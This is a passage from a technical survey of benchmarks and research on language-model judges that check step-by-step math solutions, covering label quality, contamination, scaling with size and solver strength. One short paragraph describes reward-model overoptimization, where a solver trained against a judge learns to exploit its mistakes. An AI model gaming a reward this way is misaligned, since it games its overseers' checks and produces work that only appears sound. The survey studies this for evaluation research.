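ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote them. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, and used another model to divide the solutions into steps of similar size. Three to five experts then marked each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30%, mostly because the experts disagreed. The overall score is the average of the F1 scores on the four sets, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as each set of 1,000 harder ones.

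Paying experts to find errors is expensive, so some researchers insert errors into correct solutions and therefore know where they are. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain particular kinds of error, such as circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. They also included alternative correct solutions. The collection has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, with an average of 13.4 steps per solution. Five volunteers checked a tenth of it.

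Pandit and colleagues point out that inserted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, even when they are true, so a low score on that part of the test does not mean that a judge misses false steps.

Hard2Verify uses natural errors and much harder problems. Its questions come from ten recent competitions, and most ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a judge usually cannot rely on a final answer. Labelling took more than 500 hours. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored a balanced F1 of 78 on ProcessBench and 37 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

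Kong and colleagues built VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They argue that the first error in a long proof is often a trivial slip, while the one that ruins the proof comes later. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

*LeanPRM* replaces the human experts with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model writes each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean code. If the code for a step fails, that step and all later ones count as wrong. The researchers used this method to make training data and a test set of 200 proofs.

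Most of these sets cover only mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers mainly science and logic, and explains why each wrong step is wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that use tools to carry out tasks. On that set, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 82% of steps correctly but found the first error only 66% of the time.

The sets also define errors differently. Hard2Verify would count step 4 of the cosine solution as wrong because it depends on the mistake in step 3. PRMBench labels only the steps that contain errors themselves, and ProcessBench labels nothing after the first error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, while *LeanPRM* counts any unjustified step.

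These differences can change which judge looks better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model, one on their own labels and one on PRM800K, an older collection of human labels. The PRM800K version scored 8 points higher than the other on ProcessBench but 10 points lower on Hard2Verify. The researchers think the ProcessBench result comes mostly from the treatment of missing justifications, but they have not tested this. ProcessBench solutions also resemble those in PRM800K.

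### Current scores

The table gives the best score that each set's creators reported and, where there is one, a later result from 2026. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported the later scores for ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reported the one for PRMBench in *GPRM*, for which they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge.

| Test set | Measure | Best score at release | Later score in 2026 |
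|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Balanced F1, first error | 87.9 (o1-mini) | 84.9 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| PRMBench | PRMScore, based on F1 for individual steps | 68.8 (Gemini 2 Thinking) | 74.6 (GPRM-14B) |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy, whole solution | 89.7 (GPT-5) | 86.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| VerifierBench | Balanced F1, including the explanation | 65.1 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | – |
| LeanPRM's test set | Proofs with every step labelled correctly | 80.3 (Claude Opus 5) | – |

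People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, so there is still room to improve on that set. More surprisingly, newer and stronger models did no better than older ones on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Different prompts may explain a few points. But when Wang, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning Jury*, 2026) repeated the original step-by-step Hard2Verify test with GPT-5.4, the newer model scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. The strongest judges may have stopped improving at this task, or many of the remaining disagreements may be about the labels.

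### Right answers and right reasoning

It is much cheaper to label a solution by its final answer than to have an expert read it. The cheaper method works only if right answers come from sound reasoning. On hard problems they often do not, as the ProcessBench figures mentioned earlier show. The rate of faulty reasoning rises with difficulty across all four sets:

| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
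|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

If researchers used final answers alone to mark a perfect judge of reasoning on the Omni-MATH solutions, its measured TPR would be 48% and its balanced accuracy 74%. It would reject every solution with a wrong answer, but also the 51.8% of right-answer solutions that contain a faulty step. A judge that ignored the reasoning and only worked out the right answer would score 100% on both measures. On GSM8K, the perfect judge's measured TPR would still be 96.5%.

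Studies that label solutions by their final answers measure how well judges check answers. This is a reasonable stand-in for checking reasoning on easy problems, but a poor one on hard problems. It may also hide some of the advantage of strong judges, because a judge that catches more faulty steps in solutions with correct answers is marked wrong more often. Lu and colleagues label most of their solutions this way, so the gains they report mainly reflect how often the final answer improves.

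The ProcessBench figures come from models released in 2024, and stronger solvers may reach right answers through faulty reasoning less often. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested newer models on 32 questions for which a weaker model's right answers had all come from faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions to provoke the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which has human labels for Olympiad solutions, found that most of the flawed reasoning involved logical fallacies or guessing.

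In 2026, Wang and colleagues had a group of models look for defects in 1,920 solutions to problems from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. The group flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers and 505 (33%) of the 1,536 with right answers. No person checked these flags, and some concern minor faults, so the true rate of unsound reasoning could be much lower.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues first scored judges only on whether they called each proof valid or invalid, and then also required their explanations to match the experts' analysis. The average true negative rate (TNR) fell by 12 points because judges had correctly rejected some invalid proofs without properly explaining what was wrong with them.

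### Errors in the labels

Expert labels are sometimes wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, especially for Olympiad problems. They discarded disputed solutions, which should have reduced the number of wrong labels but may also have removed the hardest cases and made the test easier than real use. In PRMBench, the volunteers approved just over 92% of the inserted errors they checked, which suggests that several percent of all the inserted errors are faulty.

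Labels from Lean have a different weakness, since the code for a step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of the steps their method had marked wrong. Claude judged most of the steps with certain kinds of coding failure to be sound, so the researchers removed proofs that failed in those ways. In the two largest categories of failure they kept, Claude still judged 26 of 60 steps to be sound. Claude can also be wrong, so this is not a measured error rate for the labels. All four commercial models they tested disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 test proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

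Wrong labels limit how high an accurate judge can score. If 10% of the solutions labelled as flawed are sound, a perfect judge would have a measured TNR of 90%. Such errors matter little when comparing a judge that scores 30 with one that scores 70, but they can change which of two judges in the high eighties ranks higher.

### Small samples

Test sets with expert labels are small because the labels are expensive. Hard2Verify has only 42 fully correct solutions, so each one changes a judge's TPR by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5's TPR of 86% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 96%.

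A judge's mistakes tend to cluster within a solution, so the 1,860 individual steps provide less information than 1,860 independent steps would. Wang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole solutions, and find 95% intervals of 3 to 7 points on either side of most single models' step-level scores. Differences of two or three points between judges are often too small to interpret.

Running the same judge several times shows how much its verdicts vary from run to run, but not how much its score would change with a different set of solutions. The margins that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report, most of them below 2 points, reflect this run-to-run variation.

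### Test problems in the training data

Contamination occurs when a judge has seen the test problems during training. The problems in ProcessBench come from public collections with published answers, so a judge may remember an answer, and then it is no longer doing reference-free judging. PRMBench carries a further risk because its original solutions come from PRM800K, which developers use to train process reward models. Zheng and colleagues removed any problem that also appears in ProcessBench before training their own judge on PRM800K, but other developers may not have done so.

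Pandit and colleagues reduced the risk that a judge would rely on remembered answers by using competition problems from 2024 onwards, most of them open-ended. Knowing the answer to an open-ended problem helps less, because the judge still has to assess the argument. This protection weakens over time because the problems and official solutions are public, and models released in 2026 could have trained on them.

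## How judging ability changes with model size

Within a family of models, larger ones usually judge multi-step solutions better than smaller ones. Judging ability improves most steeply with size among the smallest models, and those with fewer than a billion parameters often do little better than guessing. Size predicts judging ability much less well across families, and on some tests a recent 4-billion-parameter model beats an older one with 70 billion.

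In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to pick out correct solutions to grade-school math problems. They reported that a 6-billion-parameter solver with such a judge slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver without one. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques and found that larger models wrote better ones. Both groups trained their judges for the task, but most of the results below come from prompting general-purpose models.

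### ProcessBench in December 2024

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked general-purpose models to find the first wrong step in a solution without seeing a reference answer. The table gives balanced F1, averaged over the four problem sets. The scores are out of date because developers have replaced almost all of the models.

| Family | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |
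| Llama 3.1 | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Qwen2 | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |

A model about ten times larger than the smallest in its family scored 18 to 48 points higher, depending on the family. Two models trained to reason at length scored higher still, with QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time, scored 61.9, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B.

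The weakest small judges failed in opposite ways. On MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 2.7% of the error-free solutions because it nearly always marked some step as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 96.8% of the error-free solutions but found the error in only 14.8% of the flawed ones. A user could not correct both models by making them both stricter or both more lenient.

The dip in Qwen2.5's balanced F1 from 14 to 32 billion parameters comes from the choice of measure. On OlympiadBench, the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 96% of the sound solutions and found 25% of the errors, while the 14-billion-parameter model accepted 79% and found 32%. Balanced F1 stays close to the lower of the two rates, so the smaller model scores higher. A plain average of the two rates over all four sets rises with size: 33, 61, 65 and 70.

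The score for QwQ-32B-Preview calls for more caution. Zheng and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from each open model and took the most common one, but used only one verdict from GPT-4o and o1-mini. They also ran the open models once each, always taking the most probable next token. In that setting, QwQ's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1, slightly below Qwen2.5-14B's 50.5. Part of the drop may come from the decoding method, which can trap reasoning models in loops. Even so, QwQ's lead over ordinary models of its size depended on generating eight long chains of reasoning for each solution.

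### Step-level scores since then

ProcessBench scores for the small reasoning models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest substitute is *AgentProcessBench*, a March 2026 test of how well judges assess the steps of tool-using models. In the table, the number before the slash is the share of steps that each judge labelled correctly, and the number after it is the share of cases in which the judge correctly located the first error. "2507" marks a later release of the 4-billion-parameter model.

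| Judge | Ordinary mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 40.7 | 63.2 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9 / 44.4 | 60.0 / 44.4 |

Doubling the size improved every score by 1.2 to 4.4 points. It helped less than the later release did in ordinary mode, but more in reasoning mode. The best small judge scored about 20 points below Gemini 3 Flash Preview on both measures.

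### The JudgeBoard leaderboard

JudgeBoard (Bi et al., AAAI 2026) sets a simpler task. GPT-3.5 answers mathematics and science questions from easier sets such as GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini answers those from harder sets such as MATH and Omni-MATH. Each judge then receives a question and the model's answer with its explanation, but no reference answer, and must classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers rank the judges by accuracy and Elo rating.

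Eight large and eleven small models, all with downloadable weights, judged the MATH answers. Right and wrong answers were about equally common in this part of the test, so a judge that accepted everything would be about 50% accurate. The table shows each judge's accuracy on algebra, the share of wrong algebra answers it caught, and the share it caught of all 243 wrong answers in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability.

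| Judge | Algebra: accuracy | Algebra: wrong answers caught | All three topics: wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.9% | 57.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3% | 51.6% | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 69.5% | 39.8% | 53% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 36.6% | 49% |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.3% | 32.3% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% | 34.4% | 41% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67.4% | 34.4% | 39% |
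| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.7% | 26.9% | 37% |
| Llama3-70B | 60.5% | 21.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 12.9% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 15.1% | 14% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 55.8% | 9.7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.1% | 2.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.6% | 3.2% | 5% |

The weakest judges accept most of the solver's answers, right or wrong. Llama-3.2-3B caught 3 of the 93 wrong algebra answers, and its 51.6% accuracy comes almost entirely from accepting the right ones. Qwen3-32B caught 48. Both judges accepted nearly every right answer, so keeping only the answers they accept would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to about 51% with Llama-3.2-3B and about 67% with Qwen3-32B. The best judge on the list still accepted 43% of the wrong algebra answers.

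The Elo ratings make the differences look smaller. On algebra, Qwen3-30B-A3B leads Llama-3.2-3B by 106 points, which gives it an expected score of 65% against the smaller model. Most judges accept correct answers, so contests over those answers mostly end in draws.

Llama-3.1-8B rejected almost every sound solution in ProcessBench but accepted almost every wrong answer in JudgeBoard. The most likely reason is the wording of the task. In ProcessBench the judge has to locate the earliest error, which may lead a weak judge to report one even when the solution is sound, while in JudgeBoard it has to decide whether the answer is correct. A weak judge's leniency on one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its leniency on another.

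### Exceptions to the size trend

Bi and colleagues conclude that large models generally judge better than small ones, but their leaderboard has several exceptions. Gemma3-4B caught 112 of the 243 wrong MATH answers, while Llama3-70B caught 73. Qwen3-4B caught 104, while the larger Qwen3-8B caught 58. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but neither appears on every dataset. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

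| Test set | Gemma3-4B | Llama3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 60 | 62 | 64 | 69 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 81 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| MATH, algebra | 65 | 61 | 64 | 57 |
| Omni-MATH, algebra | 61 | 40 | 63 | 46 |
| Omni-MATH, applied mathematics | 70 | 43 | 66 | 54 |

The smaller models judge competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) better than the larger ones but mostly do worse on easier material. Most of the Omni-MATH answers were wrong, so a judge that accepts too many answers scores especially badly there. This explains only part of the smaller models' advantage, because Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B also score higher on a plain average of the accuracy rates for right and wrong answers.

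Qwen3-8B's poor results seem to reflect a quirk of how it responds to this prompt rather than a lack of ability, because they don't recur in two other settings. In *AgentProcessBench*, it did slightly better than the original Qwen3-4B. In JudgeBoard itself, when several copies of a model debate before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter version does at least as well as the 4-billion-parameter one on all three MATH topics.

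The strongest judge on MATH, Qwen3-30B-A3B, activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It performs about as well as the dense Qwen3-32B with roughly a tenth of the computation per token, though it doesn't save memory. It also caught far more wrong answers than Qwen3-4B, which has more active parameters. *AgentProcessBench* reports a similar result for the 2507 releases in reasoning mode, where the 30-billion-parameter model labelled 68.5% of steps correctly and the 4-billion-parameter model 60.0%. Within this family, the total parameter count predicts judging ability better than the active count.

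### Size, generation and training

Old and new models differ in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. ProcessBench evaluates enough closely related models to separate some of these effects.

| What changes | Models compared | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 32.6 → 61.2 |
| Generation | Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6 → 32.6 |
| Generation | Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.3-70B | 29.1 → 58.0 |
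| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 → 6.7 |
| Training to reason | Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.3 → 71.5 |
| Training to judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after | 19.9 → 56.5 |

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters and came out less than a year apart, yet the newer one scored twice as high. That gain is as large as the one from a tenfold increase in size within Qwen2.5. But newer releases do not always score higher, since Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than Llama-3-8B.

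Extra training in a subject can make a model worse at judging it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, scored 13 points below the general model of the same size at finding errors in mathematics. At 72 billion parameters, the specialist was 16 points behind. Specialist models may have lost some of their ability to follow unusual instructions, such as to give the number of a faulty paragraph. That would fit the last row of the table, where training on labelled steps nearly tripled the small mathematics model's score.

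A newer, smaller model can also match an older, larger one when both get the same kind of training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes judges trained to assess scientific merit, which is a different skill from checking a proof. After training, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.3% accuracy and the older Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.6%.

The effect of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to isolate. Alibaba used distillation for the Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not for Qwen3-32B. The small Qwen3 judges therefore owe some of their ability to much larger models, and distillation may partly explain the good results of Qwen3-30B-A3B. *AgentV-RL* (2026) compares a distilled 14-billion-parameter model with Mistral-Small, an ordinary 24-billion-parameter model. The distilled model scored higher on programming problems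 (64.6 to 50.3) and lower on questions that combine several facts (52.1 to 63.0). The two models also differ in family and size, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of distillation. A cleaner test would train the same small model with and without distillation and compare the two versions as judges.

Contamination could also explain some of the apparent gain between generations, as the MATH collection has been public since 2021.

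### The smallest judges

The effect of size is easier to see among models from a single generation. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in ordinary mode, with accuracy in reasoning mode in brackets.

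| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64% (83%) | 86% (93%) | 95% (96%) |
| Hard chat | 45% (47%) | 47% (60%) | 60% (79%) |
| Safety | 48% (48%) | 72% (72%) | 84% (88%) |
| Reasoning | 52% (70%) | 66% (87%) | 77% (96%) |

The reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, is the closest to judging multi-step solutions. Without reasoning mode, the smallest model scored at about chance level, and each step up in size added 11 to 14 points. Size and reasoning mode can partly replace each other, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning mode did better than the 4-billion-parameter model without it.

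The smallest judges scored below 50% on hard chat, which suggests that they slightly preferred the worse response. This category contains pairs in which the worse response looks attractive, and Jayarao and colleagues think that judges without a reasoning step rely on surface features. They conclude that a model needs a minimum capacity before it can judge reliably.

The 4-billion-parameter model's 96% is much higher than any small judge's score on MATH in JudgeBoard, but it comes from choosing the better of two responses, which is easier than judging a single answer.

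Newer models show the same weakness at very small sizes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares 21 judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose the second response about 80% of the time on attribute judgments, even after the researchers swapped the responses. On the main test of 11,765 pairs, the 0.8-billion-parameter model was right 47.9% of the time, with unreadable verdicts counted as errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests decision-only judges called Kev, and the 0.8-billion-parameter one was also close to chance, even though its developers had trained it to make such decisions.

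A very small judge also benefits less from extra attempts by the solver. In *AgentV-RL*, Qwen3 models used a multi-step checking procedure to choose among candidate solutions to MATH problems. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 128 increased the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 73.8% to 79.0% with the 4-billion-parameter judge, but only from 59.8% to 62.2% with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's accuracy was slightly higher at 64 candidates than at 128. Extra attempts make it more likely that the solver finds a correct solution, but they also add wrong solutions that a weak judge may pick.

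### Returns at larger sizes

Accuracy gains usually shrink as judges grow. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the accuracy of trained Qwen2.5 judges rose from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.8% at 3 billion, 76.6% at 7 billion, 79.9% at 14 billion and 81.5% at 32 billion. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion added about 11 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion added less than 2. Kev improved by at most 3 points between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The larger version scored 69% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, compared with 70% for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model.

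These results come from trained judges, and training may bring small models closer to the best they can do. Models not trained as judges can still need to be larger. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) screened 37 general-purpose models as judges of safety and answer quality, and only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed.

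A much larger judge may hardly help on a task that is hard enough. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) used 498 questions about cause and effect. A typical question gives a diagram of which variables influence which and asks for a set of variables that, if held fixed, would remove any link between two others. A seven-billion-parameter solver wrote several answers to each question. A judge scored each answer for validity without a reference answer, and the researchers took the highest-scoring one.

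| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 7.2% |
| Mistral NeMo judge, 12B | 6.0% |
| Most common answer | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 72B | 8.6% |
| A perfect judge | 23.1% |

The larger judge, six times the size of the smaller one, scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of about 13 questions. Neither judge's accuracy differed significantly from that of choosing the most common answer. The judges also come from different model families, so the gain cannot be attributed to size alone. The smaller judge gave its top score to 78% of the answers, so its scores barely distinguished between them. The larger judge used a wider range of scores and wrote specific criticisms, such as naming a path of influence missing from an answer, but its choices were hardly more accurate. Detailed explanations are therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

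Vaidya and colleagues wrote a program that checks answers to this study's questions against the diagram in a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In a related comparison on a smaller, easier set of questions, the program chose a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for a language-model judge. Where such a program exists, it is a better use of resources than a larger judge.

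### What size does not reliably improve

As judges get larger, they can become more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. Lu and colleagues studied 21 models and found that, within a family, larger models were consistently more accurate and rejected fewer correct solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted did not change consistently with size and often rose, for example when DeepSeek models judged other DeepSeek models. In JudgeBoard, by contrast, larger judges mostly caught more wrong answers, but none of the judges came from the same family as the OpenAI models that produced the answers.

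Consistency is not closely tied to size either. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether verdicts stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable. Some of the smaller models' results were too noisy to interpret even when the prompt was unchanged. In the Kev tests, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models each flipped 38–39% of their JudgeBench verdicts.

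*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers trained Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges were more accurate, whether they wrote out their verdicts or only output a score. Those that wrote out their verdicts also became harder to sway with misleading cues as size increased, but the score-only judges were about equally resistant at every size.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. No one appears to have fitted such a law to judges of multi-step solutions, though researchers have fitted several to related tasks.

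The oldest concern preference models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two responses people will like better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives this rough fit:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, multiplying the parameters by ten adds 1.6 percentage points, and multiplying the data by ten adds 3.5. The formula did not fit a second dataset, where behaviour changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

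*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examines what happens when a solver trains against a judge for too long and learns to exploit its mistakes. True quality first rises and then falls. The curve's coefficients change smoothly with the judge's size, so the researchers could predict the peak quality for a judge of a given size.

Later work found closer fits, but mostly for loss, a measure of prediction error used in training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a power law in the number of parameters explains 98.9% of the variation in loss. However, loss does not measure how many flawed solutions a judge will accept. *RM-R1* (2025) fits a straight line to how much training improved models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and extends it to 3 and 72 billion, but three points are too few to distinguish a line from a curve. *RM-R1* also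 mentions older judges whose 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions beat those with 20 or 27 billion.

Moral judgment offers a fit across many unrelated models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), the distance D between a model's choices and people's choices in moral dilemmas falls with its size S:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold would reduce the distance by about 21%. Size explained only half of the variation among the 75 model configurations, and a logarithmic curve fitted almost as well.

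*WorldPM* (2025) comes closest to measuring how well models judge correctness. It tests preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, partly on questions with objectively right answers. On these questions, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily as its training data grew. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two of the tests and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science, and the smallest model did not generalise to any. A curve fitted to the smaller models' results would not have predicted the largest model's improvement.

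A scaling law for judging multi-step solutions would also have to predict two rates, how often judges accept sound solutions and how often they reject flawed ones, because these can move in opposite directions as judges grow. It would need to hold the model family, prompt and problem difficulty fixed, since changing any of these can have a larger effect than doubling the judge's size.

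## Solving ability, problem difficulty and the strength of the solver

Larger models usually judge better than smaller ones, but they also solve more problems, so size may matter only because it improves solving ability. If so, a small model should judge as well as a larger one that solves problems equally well. The evidence partly supports this. Models that solve more problems usually judge better, but training can improve one ability without the other. A judge's success also depends on how hard the problem is and how strong the model that attempted it is, and these sometimes matter more than the choice of judge.

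### Fifteen models judging one another

The broadest evidence comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Every model served as both solver and judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. The experiment had four steps:

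1. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The share with the right final answer measured its solving ability.
2. The researchers averaged this share over all 15 models to measure how difficult each problem was.
3. They picked eight of each solver's solutions to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible.
4. Each judge read a problem and one solution, without a reference answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

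"Correct" here means that the final answer was right, not that the reasoning was sound.

### Correct solutions to hard problems

The share of correct solutions that judges accepted (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest, in every model family and subject area. The share of incorrect solutions that they rejected (TNR) had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

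Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges often work out their own answer and compare the solution with it. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags match if he picks either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two suitable balls out of six, but gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

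A simple calculation shows why this method would affect TPR more than TNR. Suppose a judge accepts a solution only if it matches the judge's own answer. If that answer is right with probability s, and a wrong answer from the judge matches a wrong answer from the solver with probability m, then

TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s)m

If m is 0.2 and harder problems lower s from 0.9 to 0.2, TPR falls from 90% to 20%, but TNR falls only from 98% to 84%. The judge still rejects most wrong solutions because its own wrong answers usually differ from the solver's.

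The method can do worse than guessing when a question has few possible answers. On a question with three options, a judge that always chose a wrong answer would reject every correct solution and only half of the wrong ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, it would score 44%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why judges scored below 50% on hard questions in the ordinary-language set, some of which have only three options.

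### Mistakes by strong solvers

Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The share of correct solutions accepted (TPR) rose only slightly as solvers became stronger. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge, including two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode.

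The comparison used only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, so the stronger solvers' mistakes did not simply come from harder problems. However, this selection favours problems with wrong reference answers, because a correct solution to such a problem counts as a mistake. Strong solvers make fewer real mistakes, so correct solutions wrongly counted as mistakes would make up a larger share of their total. This could exaggerate the fall in TNR but is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

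Judges can't only be comparing answers. A judge that did so would have a TNR of 17% only if its own answers were wrong at least 83% of the time, and it would then reject at least 83% of the correct solutions. But judges accepted more than 70% of the correct solutions from most solvers, although Zhou and colleagues measured this on a somewhat different selection of problems. Judges probably accept many solutions without solving the problem themselves.

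Another of their examples shows this. Two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime. That happens in 26 of the 36 possible pairs, so the probability is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution to the same problem left out the case where both people choose 2 but was consistent from then on. Although Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem, it did not use that ability when the solution looked sound. It repeated GPT-4o's mistake in its explanation and accepted the solution.

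When larger judges compare two solutions, they are also much more accurate if the correct one comes from the stronger solver. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave eight judges with 2 to 72 billion parameters pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. When exactly one was correct, the larger judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if it came from the stronger solver, but was often below 20% if it came from the weaker one.

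Stephan and colleagues call this a bias towards better models, and suggest that judges respond partly to writing style. Their evidence is that simple classifiers trained on word choice and grammatical patterns predicted 70–75% of the larger judges' verdicts. This evidence is weak, because style may also indicate the solver's strength and the problem's difficulty. Both help predict whether a solution is correct, so the classifiers might predict a judge's verdicts well even if the judge ignored style. The judges may also have shared the stronger solver's mistakes. If a weak solver gets a problem right and a strong one gets it wrong, the problem probably contains something that misleads strong models, including the judge.

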